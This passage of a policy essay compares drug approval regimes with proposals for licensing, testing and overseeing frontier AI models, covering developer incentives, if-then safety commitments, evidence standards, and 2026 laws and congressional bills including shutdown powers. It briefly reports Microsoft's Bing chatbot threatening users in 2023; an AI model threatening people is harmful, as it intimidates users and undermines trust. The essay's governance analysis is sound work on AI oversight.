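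Licensing could also protect the large companies that call for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs might reduce the number of developers, and AI Now describes the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles limit competition. An approval cost of £10 million would take 1% of revenue from a company with £1 billion a year and half from a company with £20 million.

*Certified Safe* replies that only a few companies can afford to build such models. The most capable ones cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, so approval would add fairly little to the cost. That holds for developers who start from scratch, but a small company can adapt a powerful open-weight model much more cheaply. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for small companies with few users. Lighter rules make sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical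 advice, but not if a single malicious user could cause a disaster.

The two institutes also differ on how to pay for a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours compulsory industry fees and wants a budget like those of other safety regulators, such as Britain's aviation regulator, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. AI Now agrees that fees give the FDA enough money for its reviews, but objects that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees. A fixed levy that companies could not negotiate would raise the money without giving them influence over the regulator's budget.

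### Making companies produce the evidence they promised

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, on condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Aducanumab was approved this way. Accelerated approval is a form of "approval with research".

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how accelerated approval can go wrong. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, but results from the confirmatory trial in 2019 showed that the drug did not work. The FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Confirmatory trials can also run late. In 2022, government auditors counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third of those 104 approvals had at least one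 trial past its planned completion date.

In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawing the drug. The reform gives the FDA powers that the NHS lacked in the multiple sclerosis scheme.

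A similar rule for AI would have required the laboratory trial of novices to be running when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The trial began the following month, so the rule would have required only a small change. Making a developer finish a study is harder than making it start one, because a bad result may cost the developer most of the model's revenue.

Suppose a model earns its developer £20 million a month for twelve months. The developer has promised a study that costs £5 million, reports after four months and has a 40% chance of ending sales. If it completes the study, it expects four months of revenue for certain and a 60% chance of the other eight:

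$$80 + 0.6 \times 160 - 5 = 171$$

If the developer never finishes the study, it earns £240 million, so stalling is worth £69 million. Requiring the study to be under way before release addresses only the £5 million cost, and the developer still gains £64 million from delay.

A fine would have to exceed £69 million to remove the incentive. California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would make almost no difference. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide sales, would be enough for any company with sales above £2.3 billion a year. The regulator could instead cut access automatically when the deadline passes. In the example, the cut would have to reduce the developer's revenue by at least 43% for the remaining eight months. An automatic cut would also limit the harm while the evidence is missing, which a fine would not.

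### Promises that tie safeguards to test results

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Policy researchers call these promises if-then commitments, because the developer must have certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has a certain ability. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

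The promises differ in what triggers them. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards even when the company was only uncertain about a model's abilities, as with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability. Anthropic's rule therefore put more of the burden of proof on the developer.

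OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change publicly and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind described the measures in its 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies were responding to the problem in the open-weight example, where holding back a release achieves little if a rival goes ahead. OpenAI's condition is better than acting on a guess about rivals, because it applies only after a rival has released such a system.

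In drug appraisal, a test has value when its result could change a decision, so a developer's binding promise to act on a test's result makes the test valuable. But the same company writes the promise and runs the test. A law could let developers choose the thresholds, at least at first, while requiring outside consent to weaken them.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors took the more moderate view that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before a government adopts a policy that commits it heavily.

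Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all of these in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a long run without an accident can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would still have put the chance of disaster on the tenth flight at one in eleven, by the formula used earlier for test misses.

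Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, even if it can also be a reason to postpone a ban. They list fifteen aims, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documented procedures for shutting a model down.

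They also compare current calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation, and point out that five of Bommasani's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong. By 2025, members of Bommasani's group were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal action, so the two sides hardly disagree on those measures.

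Drug appraisal partly supports both of them. Claxton and Neumann's team argued that no single standard of proof suits every decision, because some mistakes have worse consequences than others. A reporting rule imposes little burden and a government can repeal it, so it needs little evidence. Forbidding the release of a useful model imposes a much larger burden, so a government needs either better evidence or a larger possible loss to justify it. Bommasani makes a similar point about policies that commit a government heavily. But publishing a model's weights is also a heavy commitment, so by the same reasoning a developer should need good evidence before doing it.

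Casper and colleagues are too confident that process rules have little downside and will lead to better decisions. A report costs money to produce, and it has no value if nobody reads it or no official has the power to act on it. Their fifteen aims would produce evidence for courts, customers and future legislators. That evidence may be very valuable, but its benefits would take time, and the aims would not by themselves stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

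The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that prove unnecessary, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. Value-of-information analysis makes this less of a dilemma, because a government can set provisional rules now and pay for the evidence it needs to revise them. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody is producing evidence in the meantime, and AI Now credits the FDA with making companies produce it. Before the agency required studies, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked.

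### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. If the AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

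California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is similar, but gives developers less time to report incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

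| | Before or at release | After release | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | No |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 72 hours | No |
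| US executive order of June 2026 | Give officials up to 30 days to test the model, if the developer agrees | No duties | No |

None of these measures requires anyone to choose explicitly between releasing a model and holding it back for research. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to explain that judgement to the AI Office. But developers make this judgement themselves, and they do not have to consider whether another three months of testing would be worth more than three months of use.

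Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the American order requests time from developers but does not require them to give it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The order is therefore weaker than the 1938 drug law, which at least let the FDA refuse a drug within 60 days.

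In practice, officials may have more influence than the order gives them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the testing framework that followed a "de facto" licensing system. Developers had reason to cooperate, since in June the government had forced Anthropic to shut off two models within hours. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner says it is unclear which models it covers or who may read it. An unpublished framework imposes some of the burdens of licensing without the benefits of NICE's openness. NICE publishes its methods and reasons, so a company knows what evidence to bring and outsiders can criticise the result.

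On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against relying on faith in institutions and calls for evidence that others can verify.

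### Bills before the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It consists mostly of what Casper calls process rules. Another bill from the same month would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order would help only with models that the company still controls.

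Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers its own draft, which would let the government act against advanced models only where there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Critics said this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Any numerical limit is open to the same criticism, including California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was close, they could not hold back a model on the grounds that it might be dangerous and a good test would soon settle the matter, which would in effect rule out "only in research" decisions.

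Senate negotiators have considered a stronger power, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters story. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave less protection than California and New York provide now.

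If officials don't have time to act, a model goes on sale when they only have the power to block it, but stays off the market when it needs their approval. For a hosted model, the power to block is probably enough, because the government could still restrict the model later. A model with open weights should need approval before release.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wants developers to work with government experts who would test and verify the models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is more sceptical. He would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, and asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. He expected such proposals to be taken more seriously if Democrats won at least one house of Congress, and they won both in November 2026.

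The courts may end up answering Lorica's question, because the Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. When a company disputes a NICE decision, everyone involved can at least refer to a published threshold and a common unit of benefit. A judge reviewing a blocked AI model would have neither, unless Congress or the regulator had first stated how large a risk was too large and how good a test had to be.
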